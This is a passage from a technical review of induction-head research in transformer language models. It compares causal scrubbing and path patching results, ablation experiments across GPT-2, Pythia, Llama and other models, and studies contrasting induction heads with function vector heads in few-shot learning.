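- The value depends only on the token at the attended position. This recovered 90% of the gap.
- The query depends only on the current token. This recovered 51%.
- The key depends only on what the previous-token head copies from one position earlier. This recovered 79%.

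With all three restrictions in place, the share fell to 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The errors seem to compound, since multiplying the three separate shares gives 36%. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the combined result for every refinement the team later tested.

The result did not surprise the researchers. They had described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 induction heads paper, who guessed the result roughly right. Specialists evidently already regarded the textbook account as a simplification, though its weakest part may surprise others. The account did worst on the query, which most explanations of induction take for granted while they concentrate on how the key comes to hold the previous token.

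### Four refinements

To find out what the account was missing, the researchers then restricted only the queries, only the keys, only the values, or all three. The table gives the share of the gap recovered in each case.

| Explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
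| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Let four first-layer heads run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Return to 2, but simplify three of those heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The team made the first refinement after noticing that many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, in much the same way on every text. The induction heads developed with these additions present, so their weights are probably adapted to them, and a query made from the original token vector alone is unlike any that these heads normally receive. The team therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute but took their attention patterns from another text, so that the heads could add their usual transformation of a token but could not respond to the current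 text. This change alone raised the combined share from 35% to 62%.

The second refinement let the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, and using both gives better evidence that "ley" comes next. This agrees with what Scherlis found when adding two-token matches. Of the window sizes the team tried, three tokens was the smallest that captured nearly all of the benefit.

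The third concerned heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, when the current token is " Democratic", head 0.2 also attends to every earlier " Democratic". A pattern borrowed from another text would put that attention in the wrong places. The researchers therefore let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally when computing queries and keys, and recovered 91%.

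The researchers were not satisfied with this version because it identified four heads as important without describing what those heads did. It is always possible to recover more by claiming less, and an explanation that allows no replacements recovers 100%.

The fourth, more specific refinement treats the three heads as if they always attended to the current token. In the first layer, every copy of " Democratic" has the same vector, and this model adds no position information to values, so a head writes the same output whether it attends to an earlier copy or the current one. With this refinement, the queries still recovered 97%. The combined share was 86%, lower than before only because the keys were again limited to what the second refinement allowed.

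The output of these three heads hardly depended on which copy they attended to. Their attention patterns were misleading because they varied a great deal from one text to another, which suggests that the heads were gathering information from different places.

The remaining problem in the keys is that the previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. The tokenizer splits the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and at "ve" the head attends partly to "I" instead of to them. It also behaves differently after "a" and "an", and when the current token is a full stop or "to". In an appendix, the researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and borrowed attention patterns only from positions of the same kind. This raised the combined share to 89%.

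Part of the shortfall in the keys may therefore come from the method. A pattern taken from another text can attend to the wrong place at the one position that matters, which Scherlis's idealised previous-token pattern never does. This may help explain why idealised attention worked so well for the previous-token head while the keys were harder to reproduce in causal scrubbing, although the two experiments may have used different models.

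### Path patching and a second function

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) studied what appears to be the same model. It has the same design, and they also identified 0.0 as the previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. In their method, an explanation is a list of paths from the input tokens to the output. The listed paths receive the real text, and all other paths receive the same unrelated text. They measured the loss on every token of 100,000 texts, each 300 tokens long.

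The researchers scored each explanation by how much the loss on individual tokens changed when they replaced activations according to it. They compared this with the change from running every path through the two induction heads on unrelated text. That baseline averaged 0.702 nats.

| Paths included | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% |
| Add first-layer heads that read the same token | 48.6% |
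| Add longer matches, up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Add the attended token to head 1.5's keys | 73.5% |

The early steps resemble the refinements from causal scrubbing. Letting first-layer heads transform the token improved the queries from 49% to 73% and the values from 64% to 86%, but barely helped the keys, which stayed at about 55%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this to suggest that the keys also use tokens further back. They had noticed that head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so it could supply the information for a longer match.

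To find what the explanation still missed, the researchers looked at individual tokens where their restricted version of the model differed from the original. One article mentioned the musician Jon Batiste and the town of Newport several times, and the restricted version was often worse at predicting repeats of "Bat" or "Newport". It was better at predicting "Jazz" in "Newport Jazz Festival", because the article had just mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and the original model followed the induction rule and wrongly predicted "Folk".

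They concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting. Once certain tokens, such as names, have appeared in the text, the head predicts that they will appear again, whatever the current token is. It can do this if its QK circuit gives those tokens a high score regardless of the query. The scores from parroting and induction add before the softmax, and the OV circuit copies whatever receives attention. In another text, the head repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC".

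Two groups of tokens support this interpretation. On the tokens for which induction is helpful, the version with longer matches left an average error of 0.219 nats, compared with 0.907 when the whole effect was missing, so it explained 76%. On less common tokens that had already appeared in the text, the figures were 0.777 and 1.444, so it explained only 46%. (The corresponding figures for all tokens imply 44%, not the reported 55.2%, perhaps because they cover head 1.5 alone. The contrast between the two groups is therefore more reliable than the exact values.)

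The rise to 73.5% is less direct evidence of parroting, because the added paths let head 1.5's keys use the token at the attended position in any way, including parroting. But the rise does show that this token affects how much attention it receives, whereas in the simple circuit it has almost no effect on that.

A head like 1.5 could easily score high on both prefix matching and copying, since neither score measures where a head attends when there is no match. The extra attention to names is visible in the head's attention patterns on ordinary text, but researchers noticed its importance only after path patching showed which tokens to examine.

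### Why 86% and 73.5% are not comparable

It would be natural to read these figures as rival estimates of how well the same heads are understood. They measure different things. Writing L for the original loss on a token, L′ for the loss under the explanation and L₀ for the loss when the induction heads receive another text, the two measures are

causal scrubbing: (mean of L₀ − mean of L′) / (mean of L₀ − mean of L)

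path patching: 1 − (mean of |L′ − L|) / (mean of |L₀ − L|)

Causal scrubbing averages the losses before comparing them, so an error that raises the loss on one token can cancel an error that lowers it on another. Path patching takes the size of the difference on each token before averaging, so these errors can't cancel. The table uses invented losses for two tokens to show how large the effect can be.

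| | A repeated name | "Jazz" after "Newport" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.25 |
| Induction heads given another text | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.00 |
| Explanation under test | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

Here the explanation makes the induction heads too weak. The model becomes worse at predicting the repeated name and better at predicting "Jazz", where induction was a mistake. These changes cancel out, so the average loss is unchanged and the first measure gives 100%. But the explanation is wrong by 1.0 on each token. When it is missing entirely, the errors are 3.0 and 1.5, an average of 2.25, so the second measure gives 1 − 1.0/2.25, or 56%.

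Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, found that this kind of cancellation can make a false explanation look perfect. They used small artificial programs whose workings they knew. In a program that adds four digits in a fixed order, causal scrubbing correctly gave worse scores to explanations that got more of the order wrong. In other examples, an incorrect explanation recovered the full loss because better results on some inputs offset worse results on others. They found that this happens mainly when the original program makes errors, as a two-layer language model often does. They make no claim about how common it is in trained networks.

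There is still a case for averaging losses before comparing them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that answers questions about which of two animals is bigger. If the model is also biased towards common words, that bias will help on some questions and hurt on others. Over a balanced set of questions, these effects cancel out, and the average isolates how well the model compares animals' sizes. But when the question is whether a head follows a stated rule, the effects that cancel out may be part of what the head does. Comparing losses token by token is a better test in that case, because an explanation that gets individual predictions wrong has not captured the rule.

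The two experiments also covered different text. The causal scrubbing researchers used only tokens after which induction tends to help, and they report recovering less of the loss when they included all tokens. Path patching used every token, so parroting had more chance to show up as an error. The textbook accounts differed slightly too, because path patching initially let the previous-token head pass on any earlier token, while causal scrubbing allowed only the one immediately before.

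A high percentage on either measure would not show that an explanation is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare the problem to a majority vote among components that all compute the same thing. An explanation that includes just over half of them would reproduce every result while leaving out the rest. The evidence is also narrow, since all three experiments came from researchers at one organisation. Two of them apparently studied the same model, so head 1.5's parroting could be peculiar to that model.

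### Evidence from other models

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to the induction circuit and three other circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit passed two, more than any of the others. The tests found no unnecessary connections in it, and when the researchers removed the circuit, what remained showed no detectable relation to the full model's performance on the task. The circuit failed the third test, for equivalence, which required the circuit on its own and the full model to be about equally likely to do better than the other on a random example.

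Removing the circuit seems to destroy the ability, while keeping only the circuit does not fully preserve it. These results are consistent if the parts left out only assist the circuit. First-layer heads that improve an induction head's queries would behave like this, because they cannot complete a repeated sequence by themselves.

More recent work supports individual refinements using different methods. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied small attention-only diffusion models, which can use the text on both sides of a masked token to fill it in. In their two-layer models, one first-layer head supplies the token before the mask and another supplies the token after it. Second-layer heads use this information to find the same surroundings elsewhere and copy the missing token. Replacing either first-layer head's output with its average reduced the benefit of repetition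 by about 2 nats, out of a total of 3.5–3.9.

Catruna and Radoi also varied how much of the surrounding text matched. With one matching token on each side of the mask, repetition improved the log-probability of the right answer by 2.28 nats, and with two on each side, by 4.29 nats. Longer matches added almost nothing. The match needs first-layer heads for both the query and the key. In their analysis of the weights, the largest term in the attention score was the one where the same first-layer head supplied both. The token at the current position is hidden from a diffusion model, so the query has to carry information about the neighbouring tokens. An ordinary model has access to the current token, so this result does not directly confirm the explanation of the queries in the Redwood model, but it shows a similar circuit in which the query depends heavily on earlier heads.

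*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports something similar to the third refinement in OLMoE, a much larger model. Early in training, one head in layer 6 had a strong induction pattern. By the end, it attended to earlier copies of the current token instead of induction targets. Removing it still lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction task by 3.1 percentage points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer. A search based on the induction pattern would have missed this head. However, its role may differ from that of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. By layer 6, an earlier copy of a token carries information about its own context, so it matters which copy the head attends to.

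Mistral-7B's preference for longer matches is far stronger in some heads than the average over all heads given earlier. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that one head in layer 18 gives a token that follows a one-token match about 21 times as much attention as it gives an average token at the same distance. After a two-token match, the ratio is about 176. Of the model's 107 heads that clearly give extra attention to tokens after one-token matches, 101 give considerably more after longer ones.

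But these heads do not choose only by how many tokens match. The same paper selected 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token and are good at indicating the model's next prediction. It compared their choices with a rule that always picks the occurrence whose preceding tokens have the longest match with the current text. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' choice led to a prediction, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In nearly four-fifths of those cases, the occurrence they chose shared no preceding token with the current text. In one novel, they completed "said the" using "said my convict to the sergeant", from hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads seem to respond to the scene or the person under discussion as well as to the words. However, the paper ablated none of them, so it cannot show how much the model's predictions depend on this.

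## Removing high-scoring heads in large pretrained models

Olsson and colleagues removed every head in their small models, one at a time, but none in their six larger ones. Researchers who study pretrained models have mostly used a method that takes less compute. They rank the heads by prefix-matching score, remove the highest-scoring ones together, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads. This shows whether the heads that attend to induction targets are also the ones the model's performance depends on. They usually are for copying repeated text, at least as a group, but other heads often matter more for few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in the prompt.

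### Repeated random text

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can predict the second block only by copying, so the drop in average loss from the first block to the second measures how much it gains from repetition. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 nats to 0.21. Wang ranked the heads by their attention to the induction target on such sequences, then replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages.

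| Model | Heads in model | Loss on second block, before | Loss on second block, after | Share of gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 0.42 | 9.11 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% |

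The highest figure, from GPT-Neo-125M, is the least informative because removing 32 random heads from that model typically destroyed more than 60% of its gain. Wang does not count that figure as evidence. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing five random heads from the same layers destroyed at most 1.4% of the gain.

GPT-2 medium and large kept more than 95% of their gain after their top five heads were removed. The small share of heads removed can't fully explain this. Removing the top five did almost nine times as much damage in Pythia-2.8B, where they make up 0.5% of the heads, as in GPT-2 medium, where they make up 1.3%. The larger GPT-2 models probably have more heads that can do the same work. When Wang removed 47 heads from GPT-2 medium, including the top five, the model lost 93.4% of its gain, compared with 2.0% for random groups of the same size.

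Removing only the top-scoring head usually does little. Saldaña Ulloa set that head's output to zero in eight small models and compared the effect on a synthetic copying task with that of removing each of 24 random heads. In GPT-2 small, the top head has a prefix-matching score of 0.935, but the model copied very slightly better without it. In OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, removing the top head had a clearly larger effect than removing random heads, but the effect was still small. Pythia-160M lost about 9% of its gain from context, OPT-125M about 4%, and Pythia-410M less than 1%. Pythia-70M lost more, about 12%, but it has only 48 heads, and the effects of removing random ones varied so much that this loss did not stand out.

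Bajaj and colleagues used a harder test, with only one matching token. They gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, this probability fell from 0.043 with one high-scoring head removed to 0.014 with 100 removed. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.0042 to 0.0002. Removing random heads usually raised it. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no preference for the following word even when intact, so ablation could not weaken that preference much. The direction of these results supports the score, but the probabilities are small. Most heads in each model also had similar scores, so the ranking may not mean much.

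### Two rankings that share no heads

Huang instead ranked GPT-2 small's heads by removing each one separately and measuring the damage to copying. The resulting list has no heads in common with Wang's list for the same model. The table labels heads by layer and then head number, both counted from zero.

| How the five heads were chosen | Heads |
|---|---|
| Most attention to the induction target (Wang) | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |
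| Largest drop when removed alone (Huang) | 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3, 11.0 |

Wang's heads are all in the middle of the model, while four of Huang's are in the first two layers. Removing Wang's five together destroyed most of the model's copying, so the difference doesn't mean that attention patterns pointed to the wrong heads. The lists differ at least partly because they were made to answer different questions, and a head that does the copying might not rank high when removed alone, for several reasons.

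Redundancy is the best supported of these explanations, and it had the same effect in Singh and colleagues' small model. Huang's test may also be easy to pass with a head missing. The prompt repeats three words before the model has to supply the fourth, so any head that responds to a longer match can help.

Wang's experiments show that the redundancy extends beyond the five heads. From the weights alone, Wang measured how strongly each head reads from every earlier one and sorted the heads of GPT-2 small into groups. One group of 30 contained all five high-scoring heads and head 4.11, a previous-token head. Removing different parts of this group gave the following results:

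| Heads removed | Share of gain destroyed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Five high-scoring heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| Head 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

When Wang removes head 4.11 and the other 24 heads separately, the two losses add up to 15.4% of the gain, but removing all 25 heads together destroys 72.9%. Head 4.11 and the group of 24 must each be able to make up for much of the loss of the other. A researcher who removed only head 4.11 would conclude that GPT-2 small hardly depends on its previous-token head, even though the weights show that this head is the strongest source for the keys of all five induction heads.

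The five high-scoring heads and the remaining 25 show the reverse pattern. The effects of removing each group separately add up to 133.7%, far more than the 94.7% from removing both together. This is expected if the heads work in sequence, because removing the heads that supply input to an induction head disables it almost as effectively as removing the induction head itself. The sum therefore counts much of the damage twice.

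Spare capacity can take two forms. Several heads may do the same job all the time, or a later component may change its behaviour when an earlier one fails, which researchers call self-repair. In both cases, removing the heads separately has small effects and removing them together has a large one, so Wang's totals cannot show which form is present. A researcher would have to check whether the outputs of the remaining heads change after the ablation.

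Removing one head can also make it look more important than it is. Fedorchenko and Alumäe looked for the single head that mattered most in each of their speech recognisers. In the one built on Llama 3.2-3B, blocking this head from attending to the audio raised the word error rate from about 3.5% to between 45% and 56%. But another head in the same layer reads the same information and writes roughly the opposite. When they blocked both heads, the error rate was only 3.8–7.2%. Most of the damage therefore came from leaving the second head's output uncancelled. A ranking based on single ablations would put the first head at the top, although the model can do fairly well with both heads blocked.

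Early heads might rank so high in Huang's list because later heads depend on them. First-layer heads can change what every later head reads, and the causal scrubbing experiments found that such heads improve an induction head's queries. Wang's analysis of the weights casts some doubt on this explanation. Averaged over whole layers, first-layer heads in GPT-2 small write in directions that heads in layers 1 to 7 read less than chance would predict, while heads in layers 10 and 11 read them more. An individual first-layer head could still provide input to an induction head. But the explanation cannot account for head 11.0, which is in the last layer and has no later heads to influence.

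The remaining explanation is that setting a head to zero causes damage unrelated to copying. Huang used zero ablation, while Wang replaced each head's output with its average (mean ablation). Huang's results fit this explanation, because removing one of the five heads also hurt performance on addition problems. On average, the log-probability of the correct answer fell about two thirds as much as that of the right word in the copying task. Huang suggested mean ablation as a natural check but did not run it. If the early heads matter only because they write a constant, the effect of removing them should largely disappear under mean ablation.

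Until someone makes that comparison, Wang's list is the better guide to which heads in GPT-2 small do the copying, while Huang's is better evidence about which heads reduce the model's performance most when set to zero.

### Checks on the ablation itself

Huang's main purpose was to find out when an ablation supports a causal claim, and the checks apply to any of these experiments.

The ablation has to remove the intended head. Huang corrected faulty code that intervened after W_O had mixed the heads. None of the five heads identified as important with the faulty code were among the five identified with the corrected version. A short automated test can catch this mistake by checking that the intervention changes only the chosen head's part of the input to W_O.

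The measure must also be able to change when heads are removed. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, but its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, a probability of about 0.44. That probability could fall considerably without changing accuracy, as long as the word remained the top prediction. On the addition problems, the model got nothing right, so its accuracy could not fall at all. Log-probability can change in both cases. Accuracy also had little room to fall in Xu's experiment on previous-token heads, where it started at 1% to 5%.

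Huang chose the heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and measured their effects on another 100. Some heads rank high by luck, so using the same prompts for both steps would have exaggerated the effects. Luck had little influence here, since the rankings of all 144 heads on the two sets of prompts were almost identical (a correlation of 0.974).

Random heads are a fair comparison only if they resemble the chosen ones in other respects. Huang drew 1,000 random sets from the whole model and another 1,000 that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. The layer-matched control is stricter here because early heads tend to matter more. Its average drop was 0.05 nats, compared with 0.03 for sets drawn from the whole model. None of the 2,000 sets caused as large a drop as the chosen five.

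A random set matched by layer must share heads with the group under test when that group contains more than half of the heads in a layer. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang's group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched random sets therefore had to include 222 heads from the group, and removing these sets eliminated 90.5% of the gain. Removing sets of the same size drawn only from the other heads eliminated 2.9%.

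Finally, testing an unrelated task can show whether removing the heads damages copying specifically. In Huang's first run, the five heads mattered 0.14 nats more for copying than for addition, which was suggestive but not conclusive. In a larger run with 500 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.06 nats, well within the range for random heads. In the same test on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the selected heads did matter more for copying.

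### Blocking only the induction pattern

Ablation removes everything a head does, so it cannot show that a head matters *because* it attends to the induction target. Attention knockout comes closest to testing this claim, because it can remove just the attention that the prefix-matching score measures.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) compares the two interventions in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It ranks heads by prefix-matching score on random tokens and selects the top 1% and 3%, or roughly 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama. Llama's scores reached 0.98, but only about 3% of its heads scored 0.3 or more, so the 3% group includes nearly every head with a substantial score.

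The tests used artificial classification tasks. In the repetition task, the prompt labels repeating sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and sequences without a pattern, such as "Z E W F", as "Bar". The model must then label a new sequence. In a word task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". No example pair shares a word with the new pair in the same position, so the model cannot succeed by finding an identical pair.

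Each example ends with a colon and a label. When the model reaches the final colon, an induction head should attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. To block this, Crosbie and Shutova set the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero and spreads the attention over the remaining positions. They did the same at labels and line breaks. In the word tasks, they also blocked a looser version of the pattern, such as attention from a fruit to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would give 50%.

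| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 1% blocked | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Top 3% blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

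Removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama's performance on the repetition task by 31.6 percentage points, the largest drop for a group of that size. Blocking the induction pattern in the same heads lowered it by 26.0 points, 82% as much, so most of what these heads contributed to the task depended on the attention pattern that the score measures. The agreement is weaker for word pairs. When Crosbie and Shutova intervened on the top 3% of heads, blocking the pattern lowered performance only 57% as much as removing the heads did, so some of these heads must help in other ways.

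In InternLM2, blocking the pattern was consistently more harmful than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend strongly on the pattern. But some of the harm may come from where the blocked heads attend instead. A removed head writes its average output, which later layers can probably tolerate, while a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and may write misleading information from the wrong tokens. The main comparison has no control that blocks an equal number of other positions in the same heads.

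Fedorchenko and Alumäe used a broader knockout on their speech recognisers, blocking the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to any of the audio. The word error rate rose from 3.3–3.6% to 7.1–8.3% with Llama, and from 3.0–3.4% to 3.9–5.5% with Ministral. With Gemma it rose from about 4% to between 23% and 54%, depending on the training run. Blocking ten random heads from the same layers never raised the average error rate above 4.2% with any model. The high-scoring heads' attention to the audio therefore matters, but the experiment does not isolate their attention to the word the model is about to write.

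### Heads for few-shot learning

The pattern tasks are an unusual form of few-shot learning because the right answer always appears among the examples. Results from studies of ordinary language tasks are more mixed.

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) did the earliest work on a very large model. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, they ranked the 4,608 heads in Meta's OPT-66B by their importance to in-context learning tasks. Testing each head separately would have taken too much computation, so they estimated importance from gradients, which indicate how sensitive the loss is to a head's output. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy on 14 tasks hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

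Bansal and colleagues also found that the important heads overlapped to varying degrees with the heads that scored high on prefix matching and copying. The overlap made it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but it did not show what would happen without them. Also, if a model can lose most of its heads with little effect, it is a fairly low standard to require only that removing induction heads does more harm than removing random ones.

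Crosbie and Shutova also removed the high-scoring heads on language tasks and measured how much the models still benefited from examples, defined as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When the task was to distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. On film reviews the benefit fell by 113%, meaning the model did worse with ten examples than with none. The exception was hate speech detection, where removing high-scoring heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

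These results made induction heads look essential to few-shot learning in general. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that much of the effect came from other heads with similar scores. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which represent the task as a whole and which they identified as follows:

1. They ran the model on prompts for one task, such as giving the capital of a country, and averaged the head's output.
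2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They inserted the average output and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased.

A head gets a high function vector score if its output helps the model do the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt calculated this score and the induction score for every head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still related, since a typical function vector head ranked above 90–95% of all heads on induction, and vice versa.

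When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. They then repeated the experiment but spared any head in the top 2% by function vector score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads still did substantial harm when they spared the top induction heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

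The comparison somewhat favors the function vector score, which comes from an intervention on few-shot prompts, while the induction score comes from attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt avoided circularity by testing the heads on tasks they had not used for scoring, but the function vector score is much closer to what they were trying to predict. Sparing the top function vector heads also leaves in place any that perform induction, even if induction is part of how they help. The results still show that a high prefix-matching score alone is a poor reason to expect a head to matter for these tasks in a large model.

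The choice of tasks probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Crosbie and Shutova. In their artificial tasks, a model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label, whereas many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks require an answer that may appear nowhere in the prompt. The knockout also does not show which kind of head was responsible in the artificial tasks, because it would stop a head from using the earlier labels to work out the task just as it would stop an induction head from copying one.

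Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, on which induction heads generally mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The earlier comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same contrast. Olsson and colleagues' ablations are therefore consistent with these findings but do not show what makes few-shot learning work.

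### Whether few-shot learning depends on induction during training

Induction heads might still be necessary as a stage in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, but no induction head started out as a function vector head.

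Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, may help a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider whether function vector heads might combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Their ablations are evidence against this second idea, because function vector heads without especially high induction scores still matter a great deal. However, the order in which heads develop cannot show that one kind depends on the other.

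Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same 40 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss any token that completed a pair already present in the text. If "urs" is followed by "ley" a second time, for example, the model still receives "ley" as input, but its prediction of that token does not count toward the loss. The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens and removed most of the training signal for induction.

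The modified model was much worse at copying, with 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Şahin and colleagues also tested both models on tasks where the answer is one of the words in the question, such as picking the item that belongs to a certain category. The difference between the models was statistically significant on 24 tasks, and the modified model did worse on 23 of them.

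The modified model did better than the ordinary one on 13 of the 21 tasks that call for a new answer. Its accuracy was 42.3% at naming capitals, compared with 29.6%, and 78.8% at putting verbs into the past tense, compared with 54.6%. It did far worse on some other tasks, including sentiment classification (15.8% against 64.1%). Those tasks tend to have only a few possible answers, which the ordinary model could pick up from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples that did not contain the right answer, the modified model did better on 24 of the 25 tasks where the difference was significant.

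This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require a strong ability to copy. The modified model still had some induction, though, so the experiment does not show that few-shot learning could develop without any. The modified model's ten highest prefix-matching scores averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 1. Training also ended after 20,000 steps, not long after the point at which function vector heads appeared in the Pythia models, so any later benefit of induction would not have shown up.

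The surviving high scores were also misleading, because six of the top ten heads were the suppressing heads described earlier from *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, which appears to be another version of the same paper. Şahin and colleagues suggest why heads might attend to induction targets without being trained to copy. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Once each position carries information about the token before it, a weak induction pattern can arise by chance from the initial weights, and training can then adapt it for other purposes.

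### How well the ranking predicts damage

Fedorchenko and Alumäe's speech recognisers allow a direct comparison between the two ways of ranking heads. They blocked heads from the audio one at a time and took the 3% whose blocking did the most damage. Between 33% and 40% of these were also among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, compared with 4–9% for random heads from the same layers. Attention on random text therefore identified the heads that mattered for a quite different task far better than chance, but it missed more than half of them.

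The score is most reliable for choosing a group of heads to test together on copying. It does not reliably predict how much the model will lose if any one head is removed, because that depends on which other heads can take over and on what the head writes. It is also of little use for few-shot tasks with new answers, where the function vector score, which comes from an intervention, was the better predictor.

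## Why the attention pattern was a good guide to induction heads

A researcher can infer a head's function from its attention pattern only if the pattern has one plausible interpretation and the head's output fits that interpretation. To predict the effect of ablating the head, the researcher also needs to know about the rest of the model.

The experiments on induction heads suggest six conditions under which the attention pattern is a good guide. Researchers can check all six on other heads.

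| Condition | How to check it | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hypothesis names an exact target position, on inputs where no other known rule predicts the same one | Construct such inputs and measure attention to the target | Reading the function |
| 2. The head writes the identity of the token it attends to, with a known sign | Examine the OV circuit, or the direct effect on that token's logit | Reading the function |
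| 3. Much of the head's influence is a direct effect on the logits | Compare the direct effect with the total change after ablation | Predicting ablation effects |
| 4. Attention either concentrates on the target or rests on a position that contributes little | Multiply attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors | Reading the function |
| 5. The ablation measures the same behaviour as the score | Use the same kind of input and outcome for both | Predicting ablation effects |
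| 6. Few other heads can do the same job | Remove heads in groups as well as singly | Predicting ablation effects |

On repeated random text, strong induction heads generally meet the three conditions for reading a function. They meet the other three conditions only in some models and on some tasks, so the score has worked better for finding heads that copy than for predicting what happens when those heads are removed.

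### An exact target and a known output

The induction rule specifies in advance which position a head should attend to. In the repeated random text that Olsson and colleagues used, strong attention to that position has few other explanations, especially if the attention stays strong when the length of the repeated block changes. A looser hypothesis, such as that a head attends to important words, could fit almost any pattern.

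On ordinary text, different rules often lead a head to attend to the same position. Suppose an article has mentioned "the Newport Folk Festival" and the model reads "the" again. Attention to "Newport" could come from induction or from the parroting that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in head 1.5. Someone who knew only the induction rule would attribute all of this attention to induction. Even a test on random tokens shows only that a head can follow a rule, and the head may follow other rules too.

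The head's output also has to fit the interpretation. Elhage and colleagues checked the OV circuits of the induction heads in their two-layer model and found that all of them were strongly biased towards copying.

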